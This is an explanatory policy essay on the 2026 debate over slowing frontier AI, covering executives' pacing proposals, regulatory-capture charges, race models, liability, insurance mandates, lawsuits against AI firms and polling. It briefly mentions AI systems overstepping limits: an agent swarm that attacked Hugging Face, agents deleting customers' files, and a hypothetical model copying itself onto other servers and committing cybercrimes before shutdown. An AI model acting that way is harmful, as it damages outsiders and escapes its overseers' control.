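In July 2026, the AI firm employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that no firm could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

Their bosses followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk, who had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls of this kind, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according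 to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei's essay committed Anthropic, acting alone, to admit embedded evaluators immediately. These outsiders would have nearly the same access as employees, and would check the firm's safety practices and report incidents. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Limits on the speed of progress came only in Amodei's second step, in which firms in democratic countries would act together with government support. A third step would extend coordination to authoritarian states. Amodei also thought that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

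Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes two other proposals for checking models. Hassabis had already called for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models. Both proposals, like Amodei's second step, depend on rivals taking part.

Executives would say this if they felt unable to slow down alone, but their saying it is weak evidence that they do. Their actions suggest that they can slow down somewhat. Altman says OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach. In November, Amodei announced in a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic could evidently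 withstand a six-week delay, but it is less clear that any firm could withstand, alone, the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

### Safety or self-interest?

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, thought the firms were pretending to need permission to slow down. "Go ahead", he told them in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly on the most capable AI and, by their own account, a widening lead, so they could slow progress at the frontier by slowing their own work. If they insisted on a regulatory framework first, he would see that as an attempt at regulatory capture. He had made much the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, before the Hugging Face incident gave people a new reason to ask for rules.

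The economic argument behind the charge is that an audit costs about the same whatever a firm's size. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a firm with $20 billion in sales, and 20% of the revenue of a firm with $100 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which would grow with the harm a product does and so fall heavily on Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules will also suppress open-source models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to firms with closed models.

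How much of this came true would depend on the details of the law. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered Sacks in 2025 by proposing simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026 that would set audit requirements by a company's revenue and resources. Such a threshold would spare a new company with few customers, but it would be less help to one that had grown large enough to challenge the leaders, so the law could still entrench incumbents.

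The four executives also have different commercial interests. If OpenAI and Anthropic are alone at the frontier, as Sacks says, a slower frontier would give Google DeepMind and Musk's company time to catch up. Their support is therefore hard to explain as a plot to protect the two leaders, though it doesn't prove they are selfless. Trump dismissed the calls because, he said, strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy". That objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same rules would benefit Anthropic.

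Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the firms to "agree not to build it", yet in the same post he mocked the idea of suspending antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. Antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and Felstead (2026) warned in June that it might block a coordinated pause. Each firm may lawfully stop on its own, but the executives say they cannot take that step.

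### Can a firm afford to be careful?

Sacks argued that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, so after the Hugging Face episode it was good business to trade some power for reliability. This part of his case does not depend on anyone's motives. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, likewise said people need agents they can trust to do what they ask. If customers do prefer safer models, a firm that makes them would not necessarily fall behind its competitors.

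*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility in a race model. Teams that skip precautions save money, but the public may find out, in which case nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. If exposure is likely enough, taking precautions is profitable. The fraud and pollution studies suggest that customers are more likely to react this harshly when they are harmed themselves than when outsiders are. They would pay for an agent that does not delete their files, as Tsoy's model of business buyers also predicts. But an agent that reliably follows instructions is just as useful to a fraudster, and making it refuse to help with fraud protects people who aren't paying for it.

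The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports Sacks on another point, since a leader's safety rises with its lead. But that lead is the distance to the nearest rival, so two firms that are level with each other are in the most dangerous position in the model, even if they are far ahead of everyone else. A duopoly would therefore be good for safety only if the two firms trusted each other.

A cautious leader also has to consider what its rivals will do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The game was far simpler than the AI industry, but it suggests that rivals may copy a firm's restraint when they are level with it, while a firm that has fallen behind takes risks to catch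 up.

Another reply is that firms may not be trapped at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that this describes AI, arguing that people overestimate the prize, that hurrying raises risks which the racer shares, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The model by Fudenberg and Koh gives this view some support, because firms in it race perpetually when the danger is low but cannot sustain a race when it is high. Much then depends on what executives believe, since a chief executive who thinks disaster is unlikely will race even if the danger is high.

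Firms might also restrain themselves because one firm's disaster would hurt them all. Customers may distrust every AI agent after one goes out of control, and legislators may punish the whole industry. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* similarly argues that when one company faces an environmental lawsuit, others in its industry improve their environmental performance because they fear being sued next and because people suspect them of the same faults. Amodei urged every frontier AI company to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

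But a shared loss only weakly deters the firm that takes the risk. If a disaster would cost five equal AI firms $50 billion between them, each would lose $10 billion, while a firm that cut its testing short would keep all the money and time it saved. Each firm would gain from a rule that made the other four careful, but without that rule each would still be tempted to test less. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to race until it takes effect.

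## Lawsuits and insurance

Polluters lost little on the stock market beyond their legal costs, so when an AI firm harms outsiders, most of the deterrence has to come from the law. One form of legal deterrence is liability, which requires a firm to compensate the people it injures and so makes their losses the firm's expense.

Suppose an AI firm's agents have a 10% chance each year of breaking into strangers' computers and doing $200 million of damage. If the firm owes the victims nothing, it has no financial reason to prevent this. If it must pay in full, its expected bill is $20 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $5 million a year and halves the chance would cut that bill by $10 million, so the firm would install it even if no official had thought to require it.

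That example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The firm would probably still buy the monitoring, because a court could call it careless for refusing such a cheap precaution. But the victims would have to show what the firm should have done, and the firm would hold most of the evidence. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat developing frontier models like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, which are standard cases of strict liability.

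### Shavell's four tests

Governments can also write safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between such rules and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when the firm understands the danger better than the regulator does. A regulator who knows too little will set rules that are too strict or too lax, while a firm that has to pay for accidents can use what it knows to choose its own precautions. AI firms employ most of the people who understand frontier models, which is a reason to favour liability for them. The advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks, because nobody has good data on them and a firm racing its competitors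 may prefer to believe optimistic estimates.

Whether an AI firm can pay for the harm it causes depends on how large the harm is. A large firm can compensate a defrauded pensioner or a bereaved family, but not the victims of a pandemic.

The chance of a lawsuit is often low. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that a victim may never learn that a criminal used AI to find a software flaw and write an attack. Customers have difficulty suing because software companies disclaim all liability in the contracts that users must accept. Courts long ago threw out similar disclaimers for physical products, but those for software still stand, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. AI firms do seem to lack the protection that social media companies have enjoyed under Section 230, the 1996 law that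 shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, report general agreement that the law doesn't cover what a company's own model writes.

Liability is the cheaper way to supervise the thousands of businesses that merely use AI, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. Cost favors inspection for the handful of firms that build frontier models, since inspecting them would cost little compared with the damage they could cause. Lawsuits are also expensive once they begin. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that wider strict liability would make the public pay twice for much of the same cover, through their own premiums and through higher prices, because many victims already have health or other insurance.

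On these tests, liability is better suited to the everyday errors of AI products, and regulation to rare disasters and harm that nobody can trace. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that, in theory, using both is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack knowledge about risks and some firms escape suit or cannot pay damages. For example, a regulator could set a minimum standard for testing, and the threat of damages would give firms a reason to exceed it when they knew of a danger the regulator had missed.

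### A trillion-dollar accident

A hypothetical firm has $100 billion in assets and could cause $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the firm can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss would fall only from $1 billion a year to $0.5 billion. The firm declines the precaution because it would spend $2 billion a year to save $0.5 billion.

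Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages and so a lawsuit does not fully deter it. If a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of disaster by *d*, a firm with assets *A* that could cause harm *H* will take it only if

*c* < *d* × min(*A*, *H*),

where min(*A*, *H*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society would want the precaution whenever *c* is less than *dH*. In the example, the firm would need $400 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Making the possible disaster ten times worse would not change its decision, since it would still lose only $100 billion.

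Noema's article proposes punitive damages, which courts award beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. A firm bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay them, so they could help only if courts imposed them for smaller accidents that the firm survived. A court would then have to judge from a minor accident how likely a catastrophe had been.

The formula leaves out the profits that a bankrupt firm would have earned later. If the owners of the firm in the example expected future profits worth another $300 billion, they would have $400 billion to lose and the precaution would just break even. But the economists Evans and Gilpatric have shown that the wish to survive can also make a firm less careful. When its owners worry more about running out of money than about being sued, they spend less on safety to stay in business. This fits a start-up with heavy losses and impatient investors better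 than Google.

In 2024 Cristian Trout, an insurance researcher, treated judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, as the main problem with AI firms' incentives. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reached a different view of the largest firms. He asked whether AI firms could pay $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Several start-ups probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might not have been able to persuade investors to rescue them. He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash.

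This finding depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. A liability of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of every company on Trout's list, so the law would again deter them too little.

### When insurers make a firm safer

Insurance can make firms less careful, because a firm that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it because they have to pay the claims. They can charge careless clients more, inspect them, make them pay the first part of any loss, refuse cover to those who ignore a safety standard, and reject claims from those who break the terms of the policy.

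Trout's framework has two steps. He first asks whether a firm was taking too little care before it bought insurance, for reasons the insurer does not share. If the firm was already taking the right amount of care, insurance can only make it less careful. He then asks whether the insurer will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates.

How much an insurer can add depends on who gets hurt and how badly. When a model gives a customer bad advice, or a coding agent brings down a client's systems, customers have reason to punish the supplier, so an insurer has little to add. Firms also learn to be careful from frequent small accidents. Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model that copies itself onto other companies' servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

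He blames the neglect of such accidents partly on the race between AI firms and on each firm's wish to let the others protect the industry's shared reputation. He adds that a firm that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, and the founder who most underestimates the danger may race hardest.

An insurer that covered all the leading AI firms would gain from safety research whichever firm used it, and would not care which firm won the race. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, while an insurer that covers the whole street does. Liability alone is a weaker incentive for such research, because it makes a firm pay for harm but does not reward it for research that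 helps everyone. A supporter of AI liability writing for the Institute for Law & AI concedes this.

Whether insurers would do the work depends on how the government designs the market. Trout warns against a law requiring many companies to buy a modest policy, perhaps $100 million, covering all kinds of AI harm. Under such a law, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in. The largest AI firms would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers that they own and control.

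Trout proposes a narrower and more demanding mandate. A few frontier developers would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. A captive insurer owned by one firm would not count. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of that amount, but he expects them to refuse much above $500 million. The firms would therefore have to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. If they did not, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint pool at higher prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends an industry mutual, as well as raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

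Trout has a commercial interest in this subject. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks and offer dedicated cover. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

His plan would not solve the problem in the trillion-dollar example. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would save only $10 million a year if the chance of disaster fell from 1% to 0.5%, so it could not offer a discount anywhere near the $2 billion cost of the precaution. Even $20 billion of cover on top of the firm's own assets would raise the firm and insurer's joint saving only from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion. More cover is hard to find, since the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion and has to support all their other policies. The stronger arguments for his plan are that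 a mutual could insist on cheap precautions that overconfident managers had neglected, and could pay for research that no single firm would fund.

An insurance mandate would also need liability law behind it, as Hadfield and Freedman argued of AI insurance in general. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) made the same point in response to a suggestion that insurance alone could make AI firms bear the costs of their products. The mandate would do little about deliberate misuse of a model by its owner, which an owner cannot insure against, or about harm too diffuse for anyone to prove who caused it.

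### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurers have already had a chance to make a fast-changing technology safer. In 2002 California passed a law that required companies to tell residents about breaches of their personal data. People who learned of a breach could sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance, hoping that insurers would learn which protections worked and reward companies for using them.

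Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think this hope failed. They explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Because insurers could not tell good security from bad, most of them set premiums by a client's revenue and industry, so spending more on security changed a client's premium little.

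Insurers had poor data, because most companies did not have to report cyberattacks and because attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled some clients' premiums. After an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes kept the findings out of written reports so plaintiffs could not use them. That reduced the client's liability but made it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

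Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers. Few insurers employ people who can assess a frontier model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's clients at once. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require testing and incident reports without waiting for insurers.

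Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on some requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout adds that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. He argues that even crude premiums can restrain a firm, because they rise as it deploys its products more widely.

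The 2017 figure shows that insurers can protect themselves, not that they make their clients safer. Trout accepts that it is weak evidence of how well they price an individual client's risk. Schwarcz and Wolff are therefore more convincing about ordinary competitive insurance. Their evidence is weaker against a single mutual, which would have no competitors to undercut it and could borrow engineers from the AI firms, though its ownership by those firms would be a problem.

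### The nuclear bargain

The American nuclear industry has a mutual insurer, a shared insurance pool and a limit on liability. In the 1950s utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. A reactor's owner must take on all liability to the public for an accident, whoever was at fault, and must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In exchange, the law limits what the industry must pay.

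The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

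The second layer gives each owner a direct interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors, and so a reason to support the industry's inspections of its own members. An accident at one AI firm can already hurt the reputation of the others, but with a pool like this they would also have to help pay for it. A $15 billion layer split among five firms instead of 95 reactors would cost each firm up to $3 billion.

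The insurers seem to have judged the danger well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000, and a later check against actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers' figure may have been closer partly because they were cautious.

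The one large American nuclear claim came from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses during the accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in all. No American accident has yet required money from the shared layer.

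Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners do not pay for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. A legal limit has the same effect on incentives as a lack of assets, because an owner gains nothing from preventing damage above the limit.

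Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in serious incidents at American nuclear plants. But the plants also had a government regulator that could refuse them a licence, and its effect is hard to separate from the insurers'. Nuclear insurers also cover only a few dozen slowly changing sites, which they have had decades to learn about. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the cover, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested for AI catastrophes. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that insurance can work alongside a regulator, but not that it can replace one.

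### Lawsuits and exclusions in 2026

AI firms have no such bargain, and plaintiffs are testing how far ordinary law applies to them. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also accuse it of creating a public nuisance (Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving AI until the company demonstrates that such systems will act in line with human values.

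OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that in August the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations. Fear of liability may have contributed to that change, since Florida had sued in June and private suits were already under way, though the October suits came too late to have caused it. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The states have reason to hope for more, since Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety to settle a case about social media.

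Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT helped users plan mass shootings or other violence. Others have sued AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and Schonander and MacCarthy knew of one settlement as of June. A settlement compensates the plaintiff but gives other firms no ruling on what care the law requires.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims that it had used pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The case made piracy expensive but did not make training on books illegal, since two California judges had ruled for AI companies on that question in 2025. A firm can respond by buying its books, so the settlement probably changed how firms collect data more than what they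 build. It also shows that a lawsuit can cost an AI firm a lot of money when the victims are identifiable and the firm's own files record what it took.

Trout reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from general policies and are "balking" at covering the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic. Standard policies already exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An uninsured AI firm risks more of its own money, which removes the moral hazard that insurance creates, but it has no insurer to inspect it. Large firms can set money aside for claims, while business customers may refuse to sign contracts with smaller competitors that lack insurance. These changes have not yet produced the strict safety conditions that Trout hopes for.

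Lawmakers have been slow to increase the firms' liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament did not contest the decision. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires firms to report their risks and safeguards but limits the penalty to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Schwarcz and Wolff defend the emphasis on reporting because it would give insurers and regulators the data they lack. But a $1 million penalty would do little to deter a firm from skipping a $2 billion precaution.

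On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court under California's law on unfair business practices. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Their complaint quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The firms were still developing frontier models three weeks later.

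A court order of this kind would avoid the judgment-proof problem because it would stop the firms before anyone was hurt. But a judge would have to decide which models were too dangerous to build, and would know less about them than either the firms or a specialised regulator.

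## What the public wants and how strongly

The San Francisco lawsuit asks a judge to decide how much danger from AI the public should have to accept. Pollsters have asked the public versions of that question, and most Americans want more caution than their government has shown.

### Worry outweighs enthusiasm

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Adults under 30 used to be less concerned than older adults but have caught up, with 55% now more concerned than excited.

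Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared Pew's result with four other surveys from 2026, leaving out polls that let anyone sign up. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the answers people could choose. In Gallup's May poll (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said the reverse, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% took a side, including 34% who expected more good than harm. Many people who choose a middle answer therefore probably lean towards optimism, so Gallup's 9% understates how many Americans like AI.

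Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In an October Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, so the 38% is better evidence of alarm than the combined 73%, which Roser takes as the share who believe there is such a risk.

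In September, 64% of people told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Most also want the government to do more to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said in February and March that the government had done too little. In June and July, 68% said so, a difference that could be due to chance, and only 8% said the government had done too much, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that second survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Even among those in the first survey who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said the same.

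### Little trust in government or business

The same public doubts that the government would regulate AI well. In January 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had some or a great deal. The result has hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so it doesn't simply reflect opinions of Trump. Party loyalty still matters, since 57% of voters who support Trump's MAGA movement were confident.

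In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

Fox News asked voters about regulating AI, while Gallup asked all adults about businesses' use of it, and most businesses that use AI are not AI firms. The 36% and the 27% therefore do not show that the public rates the government above AI firms.

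People can consistently want more regulation from a government they distrust, just as people who think the local police are incompetent may still want more patrols. But this distrust helps AI firms oppose bills, because a firm doesn't need to persuade voters that AI is safe if it can persuade them that officials would regulate it badly.

### Safety first, whoever writes the rules

Ordinary polls rarely make people choose between two things they want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) did so with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. The survey covered 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each.

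Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three for the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Before each set, a short text described the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The proposals differed in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
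- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Their results for all seven countries together amount to

chance of being chosen = 0.437 + 0.125 × *safety* − 0.029 × *firms* + 0.029 × *international*,

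where each word in italics equals 1 if the proposal has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. A national proposal to promote innovation, with rules from the government, had a 43.7% chance of being chosen. Changing its purpose to safety raised that chance by 12.5 points, while letting firms develop the rules lowered it by only 2.9. People therefore preferred safety rules from firms (53%) to innovation rules from the government (44%).

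These gaps understate how often people favoured safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not show which purpose people preferred. In the remaining pairs, the figures imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time. When the proposals differed over who would develop the rules, people chose the government about 52.5% of the time. They chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time. Random assignment prevents this habit from distorting the results, but the order evidently mattered more to people than whether government or firms developed the rules.

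The average also hides large differences between countries. The table gives each preference in percentage points.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4† |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0† | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0† | 1.6† | 5.4 |
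| China | 1.3† | 10.5 | −4.0 |

† Too small to be statistically significant.

Brazilians slightly preferred rules from firms to rules from government, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look beyond the state where it is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. The preference for government was strongest in China, though some people there may be wary of criticising the state in a survey. Across the seven countries, people favoured government rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace.

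Political ideology made little difference to these choices, but people who thought AI riskier favoured safety more strongly. Among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker and the preference for government 8.6 points stronger than among people with none of these. Most legislators, senior officials and executives have all three, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

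Participants in the experiment answered without being told how much innovation people would lose or how much safety they would gain, and the questions did not cover frontier models or catastrophes. About 39% of participants also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, although the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

People's ratings showed weaker preferences than their choices did. The least popular combination was national rules made by firms to promote innovation, which Lundgren and Tallberg consider close to current American policy. Even that averaged about 4.5 out of 7, slightly above neutral, so there is no sign in the experiment that most people are outraged by it.

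### How much the issue weighs with voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters, regardless of which side they take. A voter may want strict rules for AI firms and still choose a candidate based entirely on the price of food.

Few people name AI as the country's most important problem. When Gallup (2026) asked people in July to name that problem in their own words, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology". The share rose to about 1% in Gallup's later polls, when 30% named the government or poor leadership. The category may miss some concern about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to it might answer "unemployment". But the result was similar when people chose from a list. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% chose AI data centers as the most important issue in an October NBC poll.

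NBC's November exit poll seems to contradict this. In it, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. Asking for the most important problem makes people choose among issues, while the exit poll let voters call as many issues important as they liked. In the exit poll, 90% of voters called corruption a crucial or major issue, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. AI and data centers came well behind at 56%. On average, voters gave nearly four of these five issues that rating.

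People also tend to say an issue had some influence on them when a pollster asks about it directly. The polling company TrueDot tested this in late October by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two groups. When it asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. In that group, the share answering "a lot" or "some" was 33%. OpenAI paid for the poll and would presumably have welcomed a low number, but because the groups were random, the difference in wording is the most likely explanation for the 24-point gap.

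The exit poll also combined AI and data centers in a single question, so a voter angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as one afraid of human extinction. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, and general distrust of AI and its industry in 13%.

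Support for data centers also depends on where they would be built. Lundry cites a poll of New Jersey voters who split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for data centers in the voter's own town. Many of these opponents apparently accept that data centers must go somewhere. Their opposition puts pressure on an AI firm's construction plans, but it is weak evidence of how they want the firm to test its models.

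Opinion on data centers has changed much faster than opinion on AI. Between two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error.

An exit poll cannot show how people would have voted if an issue had not existed. A lifelong Democrat may sincerely call AI a major factor in their vote even if they would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Exit polls also exclude people who did not vote. Like other polls, they have margins of error, so Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, advises readers to treat them as estimates.

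The August survey came a little closer to measuring an effect on votes. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the causation could run the other way, because Trump had promoted data centers loudly and voters who were turning against him may have turned against data centers too.

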